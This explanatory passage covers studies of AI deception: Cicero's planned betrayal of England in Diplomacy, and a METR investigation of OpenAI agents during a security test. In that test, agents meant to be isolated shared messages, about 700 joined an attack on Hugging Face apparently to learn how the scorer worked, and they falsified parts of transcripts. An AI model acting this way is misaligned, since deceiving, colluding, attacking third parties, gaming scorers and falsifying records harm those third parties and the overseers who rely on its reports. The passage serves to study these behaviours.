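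A change of plan may not explain every case. In *AI Deception* (2024), Park, Goldstein and colleagues describe a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England against such an invasion. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero had not simply changed its mind, because it had arranged the betrayal before making the promise.

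The promise was functional deception, but it is harder to say whether Cicero also intended to deceive England. Its language model wrote to one recipient at a time, and a separate model that imitated people supplied the language model with orders for later turns, so a reassuring message to England could have come from imitation. The orders used to generate each message would be better evidence of intent than the messages alone.

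Later games suggest that deception was not Cicero's main strength. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. They translated messages into formal descriptions of moves to compare what players said with what they did. Cicero consistently outplayed people, which the researchers attribute to its strategy, but it had difficulty with both deception and persuasion.

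### Inferring motives from agents' messages

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have had no contact with one another shared messages during a security test, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal its answers. METR based this on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, so it could compare what agents told each other with what they wrote privately and what they did. But the volume of material forced METR to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing.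 The OpenAI agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them.
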